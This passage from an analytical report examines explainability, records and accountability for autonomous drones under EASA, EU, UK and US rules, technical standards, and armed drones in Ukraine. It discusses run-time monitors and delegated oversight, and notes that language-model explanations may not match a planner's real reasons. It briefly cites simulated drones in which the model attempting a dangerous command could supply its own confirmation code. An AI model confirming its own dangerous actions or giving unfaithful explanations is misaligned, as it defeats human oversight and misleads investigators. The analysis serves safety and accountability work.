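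A record of a system's inputs and outputs can still omit the values computed in between. EASA uses "AI-based system" for the whole assembly, which can include conventional software as well as a neural network. If the assembly includes the planner, the inputs are images and the output is a command to land. The record could then omit the detector's 0.07, the estimates for the other two sites and the weight of 200. Experts could recover these numbers by rerunning the same software on the recorded inputs, but only if the maker had kept that exact version.

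The data should show when communication between the system and the end user was degraded, and EASA suggests recording what users do at their workstations, for instance with images of the screen. These records are the most helpful ones for the overseer because an investigator could use them to tell whether the overseer had a fair chance to respond to the low-battery alert.

### When nobody is there to read the explanation

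EASA wrote these objectives for Levels 1 and 2 and left Level 3 for later. Operational explainability is hard to apply to a flight with no end user. The timeliness criterion, for example, means little if nobody receives the explanation until the drone has landed.

Development and post-operations explainability doesn't have this problem, because the certifier still needs to understand the drone's limits before it flies and the investigator still needs the records afterwards. EASA also allows for systems that nobody can fully explain. Safety risk mitigation, one of the four parts of its framework, deals with the risk that remains when a company can't explain a system well enough to meet the other objectives. A run-time monitor could be one way to reduce that risk.

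EASA's second safeguard is to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. It grades aircraft software by how much harm a failure could cause, from A for the worst down to E. It will initially accept supervised learning, the usual way to train a detector on labelled images, only if no part containing machine learning is graded A or B. Whether this rules out a landing-site detector depends on how severely the company and the authority rate a failure to detect a person.

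The draft that EASA published in June 2026 does cover Level 3, along with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. According to mefby, the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. Under delegated oversight, the system that replaces the human monitor could immediately use a confidence score or a failed ODD check, but it would have little use for a paragraph in English, so the most useful operational explanation for flights without people may be a few numbers that another program can act on.

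mefby also describes a proposal called net safety benefit. If a company shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. The 2024 paper adjusts its objectives to the assurance level, so a drone with an excellent safety record might face lighter demands. That is a reasonable way to avoid blocking safer aircraft. But a good record doesn't help the person on the playing field to find out what went wrong, so EASA should leave the recording objectives out of any such discount.

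In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggested questions that an authority could ask a company even before formal rules exist. One question asks whether the human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". The operator of the delivery drones could probably defend having one person for 20 drones on a calm day, but it would have much more trouble explaining what that person was supposed to do once a link had dropped. EASA also suggests asking what the system should *not* be used for, and that question might have raised the issue of playing fields.

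### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A drone that picks its own landing site with nobody overseeing it is at Level 3, so the proposal doesn't cover the flights for which records matter most.

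Explainability is one of the main elements of the proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that explainability during operations helps people understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

EASA would not allow certified systems to keep learning while in use. Developers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled and documented process. This may help accountability as much as more obvious provisions do, because after an accident the version that made the decision would still exist, and experts could rerun it.

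The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, but they also have long experience of automation behaving unexpectedly.

Taken literally, the association's standard would exclude nearly every neural network that processes camera images, because people can track the inputs and outputs but can't fully understand the processing. It would also forbid a drone that has lost its link to choose a landing site. But a drone that is running out of battery will come down anyway, so a site has to be chosen somehow. The operator could have someone mark approved emergency sites on a map in advance, but the drone would still have to check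 whether anyone was standing on them.

The proposal was still some way from becoming law in September 2026. Ryan reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. It intends to amend several regulations, including those on drone design, drone operation and U-space, the EU's system of automated traffic services for drones. Until those amendments pass, the rules for a delivery company's flights won't include EASA's explainability objectives.

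In the same Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, says EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 3A systems before 2035 or Level 3B systems before 2050. EASA didn't give these dates in its own comments to the magazine. They also seem a poor guide for drones, because a drone that lands itself after losing its link already makes a decision that nobody can override.

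### How the EU's AI Act reaches drones

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including drones, if an outside body has to assess the product. A detector that keeps a drone from landing on people looks like a safety component.

But most of the Act doesn't apply to such a drone directly. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed drone rules on AI safety components. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements. "Take into account" leaves room for adaptation, so the aviation rules may be stricter or looser than the Act's.

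Three of the requirements concern explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system performs. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A drone maker could arguably satisfy the general wording with entries such as "site classified as clear", without keeping any images. EASA asks for considerably more in its concept paper.

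Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here the drone operator. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The operator learns from them what explanations the product offers, but Article 13 doesn't set a standard for how faithful those explanations must be or require any information to be given to people on the ground.

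Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This requirement is the hardest to reconcile with unsupervised flight, because a stop command can't reach a drone without a communications link, and stopping a drone in the air can make it fall.

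According to mefby, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight plausibly satisfies it while the link works. Delegated oversight is harder to defend, because the article is about oversight by people and this oversight is done by another machine. EASA could argue that people oversee the flight through the limits they built into that machine. This argument is stronger if the machine uses its own sensors than if it relies on the detector that missed the person.

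Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation, but it almost certainly wouldn't help the person on the playing field. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that a deployer bases on certain high-risk systems. Those systems are defined by a separate list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, which doesn't include flying a delivery drone.

AI that evaluates workers is on the list, so if the company dismissed the overseer partly because such a system had scored their performance as poor, the overseer could demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. The person the drone landed on would have no such right and would have to rely on a lawsuit, where the new Product Liability Directive may force the maker to present its evidence in an understandable form.

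The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases, as EASA notes. Under the original text, the requirements for AI in regulated products were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. These dates matter less for drones than for most products, because the requirements apply to drone makers only through new aviation rules.

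### What EU drone law already says about autonomous flight

The EU's drone regulation, which took effect before the AI Act, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. EASA's guidance on the definition excludes flight phases in which the pilot can't intervene because of an emergency procedure or a lost link. Under that guidance, the operation in the invented accident wasn't autonomous, even though the drone chose to land on the playing field without any human involvement.

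The exclusion is sensible because almost any drone can lose its link, which could otherwise briefly turn any ordinary flight into an autonomous one. But it also lets an operator avoid the "autonomous" label even if its software makes the most dangerous decision of the flight alone. A better test might be how much the software decides after the link drops. A drone that compares three landing sites and judges whether they are empty decides far more than one that simply descends on the spot.

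When an operation does count as autonomous, the operator must still make sure that someone has each of the responsibilities a remote pilot would normally have. This rule provides accountability without depending on explanation, because it determines in advance whom an authority can question. It would be useful in the excluded cases too. If it had applied to the delivery company, the company would have had to name the person responsible for choosing emergency landing sites, who might then have noticed that the list had no rule about playing fields.

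The design rules for several classes of small drone also require a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight, so as to reduce the effect on people in the air or on the ground. The rules require predictability rather than an explanation. This is probably better for bystanders, provided that "predictable" covers where the drone will land as well as the manoeuvre it will make. For example, a bystander who knows that a drone "will land on the nearest ground it classifies as clear" still can't tell whether it will come down on a school's playing field.

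For riskier flights, the operator normally has to carry out a risk assessment. The method in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) has ten steps, starting with documenting the proposed operation. If the route crosses different environments, the operator may have to repeat some steps for each. The assessment is a kind of explanation that the operator gives before the flight, and an authority can reject it. The assessment would be a natural place to ask what the drone does if it loses its link and its battery at the same time.

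Such questions will come up more often as long-distance flights spread. EASA surveyed 11 countries and found that 496 of 2,486 active authorisations, about a fifth, covered flights beyond visual line of sight, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA wants to amend the drone rules so that such flights can grow quickly across the EU. The changes quoted in the Unmanned Airspace article concern traffic services and collisions with other aircraft, so approvals could become faster before any rule requires an explanation of what the drone does.

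### Norway and the United Kingdom

Norway isn't in the EU but applies the EU's drone rules through the European Economic Area. The Norwegian government's white paper on drones goes further than those rules by calling for algorithms the public can understand, but this is a policy goal that an injured person couldn't enforce against an operator. Norway could, for example, act on it by requiring operators to publish a plain description of where their drones may land in an emergency.

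The United Kingdom took a different approach to AI in general. In 2023 its government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields, without giving the principles legal force. Three of these are appropriate transparency and explainability; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people should be able to challenge harmful outcomes. Listing them separately is useful because an aviation regulator that had obtained an explanation from a drone company would still have to ask who is accountable for the flight and how an injured person can complain.

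British drone policy is currently mainly about access to airspace. *UK Plans for BVLOS Drone Airspace Sharing* (Ryan, 2026) describes a July 2026 plan to let drones that fly beyond visual line of sight share airspace with other aircraft and rely less on restricted areas. Other aircraft would lose some protection, because a restricted area keeps most of them away from a drone however badly the drone's software performs.

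### The United States

The FAA's approach relies more on holding companies responsible than on requiring explanations. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Current American rules for small drones make an individual remote pilot responsible for each flight. Part 108 would move most of that responsibility to the company, which would need a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate.

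The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for its flights as a whole, and flight coordinators to oversee the drones from day to day. Trevor Wischnewsky's job over Dallas resembles the coordinator's. The drones would fly themselves, and coordinators would give them a few simple commands, such as to return or land, instead of steering with a joystick.

This is a sensible way to treat someone who watches 10 drones at once, because they aren't flying any of them. The flight coordinator may also be harder to use as a moral crumple zone, since the company would be the first to answer for the landing on the playing field. But the company could still blame the coordinator, as the person on duty, for reacting slowly to an alert.

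Operators would have to keep records of flights, maintenance and training, and report accidents and certain malfunctions. Manufacturers would have to declare that their aircraft met FAA-accepted standards. An inspector could use these records, reports and declarations to find out who maintained the battery, how the company trained the coordinator and which standards the manufacturer declared. None of these duties would require the drone to give reasons for what it did. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, so details may change.

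The FAA takes a similar view of AI in general. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people and companies who build and use it. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, much as EASA does.

The American proposal, Part 108, is therefore clearer than EASA's guidance about who is responsible for an unsupervised flight, but less clear about what evidence the flight should produce. A company that followed only Part 108 could name the responsible supervisor within minutes but still have no images from the drone's approach to the playing field. Part 108 leaves much of the technical detail to industry standards, so those standards might have to require companies to keep such images.

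## What do technical standards ask for?

A technical standard is an agreed way to build, test or describe something. Standards are usually written by committees of engineers from companies, universities and authorities, and they are not binding on their own. A standard gains legal weight when a regulator relies on it, as the FAA would under Part 108, or when a delivery company writes it into a contract with a drone maker. A court may also consider a standard when deciding what a careful maker would have done.

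When regulators accept a standard as a way to comply with their rules, the standard can define what is enough to comply. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the classic example of DO-178C, an aircraft software standard. An international committee wrote it, and the FAA and EASA each accept it in their own guidance. If they accepted a standard for drone recorders that didn't mention images, a maker could keep no images and still comply.

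ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options, so a maker can comply with the standard without following any of its recommendations.

### IEEE 7001: grading transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the standard that comes closest to addressing whether a drone must explain its actions. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published it in March 2022, and it is free to read (IEEE, 2022). The details below come from *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, which describes the 2021 draft.

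The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of an action, provided by a system "or its designers" in a form meaningful to the recipient. So the maker's engineers could provide it instead of the drone. "Honest" rules out deceptive as well as false information. The operator's account of the accident, which was true but pointed to the battery, might fail that test, but an assessor would first have to know about the detector's mistake.

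A system gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. These levels are unrelated to EASA's levels of automation. For the general public, the system must first identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Safety certifiers get documents on how the maker specified and tested the system. At higher levels, they may also get a simulation, the source code, and whatever they need to repeat the tests. For lawyers and expert witnesses, the score depends on the company's conduct. The first requirement is certified quality management. Higher levels call for an ethical risk assessment, then ethical governance, and finally complete audit trails, which might show who set the planner's weight of 200.

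The other two groups are users and accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues give their levels for robots in shortened form:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
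| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

Suppose the delivery drone comes with a manual that covers emergency landings and a simulator that lets the operator try out routes. The drone can't answer questions. Its recorder keeps every camera image, the sensor readings, commands and motor outputs, and the planner's scores for all three landing sites, but in the maker's own file format.

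The drone meets levels 1 and 2 for users but reaches only level 2 for investigators. Its file format fails level 3 for investigators, and each of their levels builds on the one before. The drone therefore can't reach level 4, even though the planner's costs of 15, 19 and 60 are the reasons for a high-level decision, which level 4 requires.

A rival drone could score higher but give investigators less information. If it took a picture every ten seconds, logged its data in an open format, and recorded the decision "land" with the reason "site clear", it would apparently reach level 4, because the draft describes what a recorder must do only in very general terms. Requiring a common format makes sense, because investigators can then read the log without the maker's help. But an authority that compared only the scores would pick the drone with the less informative log.

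The "what would you do if...?" function is probably the most useful one for unsupervised flight, because an operator can use it before the flight. Someone planning the route could ask what the drone would do if it lost its link and its battery near the playing field. The levels for users don't build on one another, so a maker could offer this function without the "why" function.

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered both functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. A maker could now add a language model that answers such questions fluently, but the answers might not describe what the planner would do. An assessor who only checked that the function was there would miss any mismatch. The working group knew that explanations can mislead. Its members disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or people needed an account in context. Such an account could introduce errors because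 the system would be interpreting what happened.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a drone with a decent manual would comply even if it recorded nothing. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a system complies, and want makers to report the score for each group.

Under the draft, an ethical risk assessment determines which levels are high enough. In one worked example, a fictional company designing a hospital cleaning robot decides that the robot needn't log its reasons, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The maker of a drone that chooses where to land would find it harder to justify leaving out such a log.

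### Principles and definitions from NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles for explanations instead of levels. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
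- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is close to what we have called faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. "The detector gave a 93% chance that the site was clear" would be an accurate explanation of a bad decision. The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a heat map that fails the random-weights test would satisfy it, but probably not the accuracy principle. The report sets no minimum level of explanation accuracy because researchers were still working out how to measure it.

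The principle of knowledge limits suits a classifier better than an aircraft. A bird classifier shown a picture of an apple can report that it found no bird, but a drone with a failing battery still has to land.

NIST's report doesn't require anyone to provide explanations or keep records. Phillips and colleagues recognise that some AI systems may not need explanations, and offer the principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

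Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254) in September 2025. This guidance covers what different people want from explanations and which methods might provide them. Its list of people includes the "AI subject", which presumably covers the person on the playing field, whom EASA's list leaves out. An annex discusses the drawbacks of explanations, including excessive persuasion and information overload.

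The definitions in ISO/IEC TS 6254 could cause trouble after an accident, because an explanation doesn't have to identify what affected the drone's decision. The March 2025 draft distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, from a "justification", which gives a sufficient reason for the decision without assuming anything about what caused it. Either counts as an explanation once someone puts it in a form people can understand.

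Suppose a language model writes that the drone chose the playing field because it was flat. Flatness might be a sufficient reason to prefer one site to another, but the planner does not take it into account. The sentence could still qualify as an explanation under the draft's definition, so an investigator who cites TS 6254 should ask specifically for rationales.

TS 6254 is voluntary guidance and requires neither explanations nor flight records. It costs 204 Swiss francs on ISO/IEC's website, which is a lot for a bystander who wants to know what a drone's maker meant by "explanation".

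### ARP6983/ED-324: evidence of how the maker built the software

SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 group are jointly writing an aviation standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic systems.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains why existing standards don't suit neural networks. People design conventional software to be readable and can trace its source code back to requirements, but nobody can do this with a neural network's weights. Checking that tests have exercised every part of the code also helps little because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

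The draft asks for "learning assurance" in place of that readability. This is evidence that the maker found and corrected errors in the learning process. The maker has to set requirements for the learned component, manage the quality of its data, test the trained model, and show that it performs as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did in development. After the accident, investigators could use the records of this work to check whether the test images included people lying on grass.

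These records cover development, not flights. The committee's outline does not require the system to explain its decisions. The first issue also leaves out human factors, so guidance on what an overseer needs to understand will have to come from elsewhere.

The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished product. It wants measurements of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is a good objection, because a maker could document every step and still end up with a detector that misses people lying down. But a test of the finished detector can also miss this flaw if nobody thinks to include people lying down, so an authority would do well to ask for both records of the development process and measurements of the trained model.

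Neither kind of evidence guarantees that the detector will never miss anyone. In the presentation, the committee equated safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds and accepting some errors. Missing the person on the playing field might have been one of those errors.

The standard is also late. The committee's first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first issue will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and won't cover software in the two most critical grades. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

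### ASTM F3269: limits on what the software can do

ASTM's standard F3269-21 covers run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch from the complex software to a simple backup. ASTM published this edition in November 2021 and lists it as active. The maker doesn't need the complex software's source code. In one of the standard's examples, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the human pilot is the component that nobody can fully vouch for.

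The designer has to calculate where this protection works. For each backup, or recovery function, the designer finds the set of situations $D_{RF_i}$ in which it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set $D_{M_j}$ in which it can detect misbehaviour. The protection covers

$$D_{RTA} = \Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Bigr) \cap \Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr).$$

At least one monitor and one backup must therefore work in the same situation. Suppose the drone's only backup is to land at an approved site within 1 km, and its only monitor is a heat camera that can't tell people from sun-warmed grass on hot days. The protection then covers only cool days within 1 km of an approved site. The drone in the invented accident had no approved site that close, so the protection didn't cover it in any weather.

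The designer must also ensure that the protective system operates only within its coverage. If the designer had included a lost link combined with a failing battery among the drone's possible situations, the operator would have had to choose a different route or arrange more landing sites. That could have protected the person on the playing field, while an explanation after the landing could not. If the designer hadn't thought of that combination, the calculation wouldn't have helped.

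None of the "shall" requirements obliges the maker to provide an explanation or keep a flight record, so a drone could comply and still leave investigators with no evidence of when the monitor intervened. ASTM also considers it a benefit that makers can upgrade the complex software after certification with few changes to the approval. Investigators therefore have a reason to want a record of which version was flying.

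### What aviation prefers, and what drone makers use

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Explanations | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published | For users, only at levels 3 and 4 | Of flights, if the maker aims for a score for investigators |
| NIST's four principles | Published report | Recommended for systems meant to be explainable | Not required |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published guidance | Describes methods but doesn't require them | Not required |
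| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Apparently not required | Of development |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published | Not required | Design requirements and limits, but not flights |

Aviation's own committees have favoured evidence about how makers build a system and set its limits. This suits certification because an authority has to decide whether a drone may fly before there is any landing to explain. The authority can repeat a test or check a limit, but it would learn little about the next landing from an explanation of one safe landing. EASA still has objectives for explanation, and under the FAA's roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, people should be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions.

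The FAA has already used this kind of evidence to approve a way for Collins Aerospace to show that its small neural network meets certification rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the conditions the network was designed for, its training data and its test results. A pilot decides whether to follow the network's advice, so this is a much easier case than a drone that picks its own landing site.

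There is little public evidence that drone makers use any of the five documents. ASTM's committee wrote F3269 with drones in mind, and engineers have adapted the ground-collision system from its example to both small and large drones. These adaptations show that the method can work on drones, but not that drone makers follow the standard. IEEE 7001 covers drones, but Winfield and colleagues assess only two imaginary systems, a teddy bear and the hospital cleaner. ARP6983/ED-324 has no final version for makers to comply with yet.

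A delivery company could require level 4 for investigators in its next contract with a drone maker, even if no authority has adopted one of these standards. The contract should also require the recorder to keep every image the detector processes, because a drone might reach level 4 while saving only one picture every ten seconds.

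## What changes when the drone is armed?

A delivery company can demand a better recorder in its contract with a drone maker, but people attacked by an armed drone cannot set terms for the army that sent it. That army has no obligation to tell its enemy what the drone did, and it has military reasons not to. Anyone investigating the attack usually has to start with the wreckage.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

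On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The memory of its commercial minicomputer wasn't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept it on course and the code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it could recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it selected its own target, such as propane tanks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously.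 Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

All of these accounts, including The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), draw on a single New York Times investigation, so they don't confirm one another. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Its reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees the strike. Still, a missing antenna is hard to explain if someone was steering the drone.

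Investigators can learn more from the wreckage about what people decided than about the drone's last seconds. The stored route shows where they sent the drone, and the code shows what they prepared it to attack. Neither shows how the software interpreted the scene as the drone reached the building. The drone may have aimed at a tank and clipped the building on the way, or it may have mistaken part of the building for a tank. Without the camera's images, investigators probably can't tell which. But they can still ask why someone sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

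They were also lucky to have so much to examine. Some of the drones exploded, but others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so the best evidence may well have come from weapons that malfunctioned. Russia could also encrypt the memory next time. An army has a better reason to do this than a delivery company, because an enemy could recover the software from a readable recorder that survives a crash.

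Many of the records a court would want never have to leave the base. An army could keep the mission order, the exact software version, the test results and the name of whoever approved the launch. These would show what people knew and chose before the flight, though not what the camera recorded.

### Ukraine's own autonomous drones

Ukraine may have used such weapons first. The Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about an attack near Bakhmut two years ago by ten quadcopters that had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths. The outlet has links to the Ukrainian government.

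If the account is accurate, even the people who launched the drones didn't know what the drones had detected. A flight over the area could show them a burnt truck, but not whether one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender, in which case the law would have protected him from attack.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages. According to Meduza, however, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

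Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that a human check achieves much, because operators are under pressure to defer to the software. The experiment on intrusion alerts partly supports this worry, since many participants abandoned correct answers after reading the software's explanation. But it doesn't show that human checks are useless. A person who can look at the video and has time to refuse could still prevent some mistakes.

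### What the law of armed conflict asks of people

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, puts duties on states, the parties to a conflict and individuals. A drone has no duties under it. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the legal assessment into two questions. Is the weapon unlawful by nature, for example because nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects? If not, is this particular use of it lawful? Most of the debate is about the second question, which depends on three principles:

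| Principle | What the attackers must do | Where an explanation could help |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or their property | In tests, to find out which cues the software uses to recognise a target |
| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Before launch, to show what the software counts as harm |
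| Precaution | Take feasible measures to reduce harm to civilians | Before launch, to show when the software would call off an attack |

Proportionality depends on what the attackers expected, so the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether they broke the law. An explanation can change what the attackers expect only if they receive it before the launch, but one that investigators extract from the wreckage may still show what the attackers should have foreseen.

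Salmanowitz, then a law student, wrote about a research programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. She argued that explanations wouldn't make a weapon better at telling soldiers from civilians, but they would show operators the limits of its ability. Commanders could then argue about whether a weapon was accurate enough, instead of whether anyone could predict its behaviour at all. They could watch it in simulations, read its explanations and decide which tasks to give it. If it later attacked civilians, investigators could trace responsibility to whoever made that decision.

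This is a good argument for explanations during testing. Suppose engineers discover that a detector recognises military lorries mainly by their green paint. A commander who knows this can foresee errors in a farming district, and could not easily claim afterwards that they were unforeseeable. Wood's view that people mainly need to predict a system leads to much the same practice, except that commanders would learn from training with the weapon rather than from explanations of its decisions.

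Salmanowitz also suggested allowing a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. That seems much less safe. If the detector mistakes a bus for a military lorry, the explanation "military lorry, no civilians nearby" could meet every criterion. Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated drones had a similar weakness, because the model attempting a dangerous command could also supply the confirmation code.

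Proportionality also requires somebody to judge how much harm to civilians a military gain can justify. Salmanowitz notes that operators could set thresholds in advance for particular kinds of target. The software could accurately report the relevant threshold after every attack. But a person would have chosen the number, as with the weight of 200 in the landing planner, and only a person could justify it.

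### States and commanders

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and owes reparation if they break the law. Victims don't have to identify a guilty individual or find out how the software worked. Victims of the Zaporizhzhia attack would have to show that the drone belonged to Russia's forces and that the attack was unlawful. It would be harder to find a court with authority over Russia and then collect the money.

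A criminal conviction requires a guilty person. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a drone can't do. Prosecutors would therefore have to look for the crime in a human act, such as the decision to launch.

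Criminal prosecution can be difficult because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of target rather than a specific victim, and asks who intended the three deaths. He thinks prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact, which is a military version of the responsibility gap.

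The size of the gap depends on what the commander could foresee, so records from before the launch are valuable. If test reports showed that the drone often hit buildings near its target, and the commander had read them, prosecutors would have evidence of what the commander knew. That evidence still might not prove intent, since recklessness and intent aren't the same. If nobody had tested the drone near buildings, the lack of tests might help show that the state hadn't taken feasible precautions, though it would be weaker evidence against any one person.

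### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews its weapons under its own policies.

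The reviewer does much the same job as a delivery drone's certifier and needs similar evidence, including test results and the conditions the designers planned for. Explanation methods could help the reviewer find faults such as the reliance on green paint. Afterwards, the review could show which risks the state knew about.

But the reviewer works for the state that wants the weapon, and the state doesn't have to publish the result. In Bovens's terms, the review often has no outside forum. An injured civilian might never learn whether anyone reviewed the drone or what the reviewer thought of its detector.

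Software updates make the review even harder. States have been discussing possible rules in a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word could allow too much.

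A small change to the code can have a large effect. But an army that updates its software every week might skip full legal reviews altogether if every change required one. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests on every version and start a full review if the results changed noticeably.

### Where the human decision sits in a swarm

The drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they probably weren't sharing what they saw. When drones do act together, an investigator may not be able to trace the decision to any one of them. Burak Oktenli examines this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) and describes three ways a swarm can turn many readings into one action.

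In one kind of swarm, a small group attacks only when each member's threshold is met. Oktenli considers accountability relatively easy to trace here because people's confirmations are explicit and recorded. This advantage depends on the people, because if software alone checked the thresholds, the log would be just as tidy but would contain no human confirmation.

A larger operation can succeed when enough of its drones reach their targets, and its designers accept that many will be lost. Responsibility spreads across the whole group, and no single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful. Investigators would need a record of what the group did, but the drones whose data they need might have been destroyed.

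In other swarms, a leader coordinates the rest. This makes it easier to find where a decision was made, but an enemy who misleads the leader also misleads every follower. Investigators would have to ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

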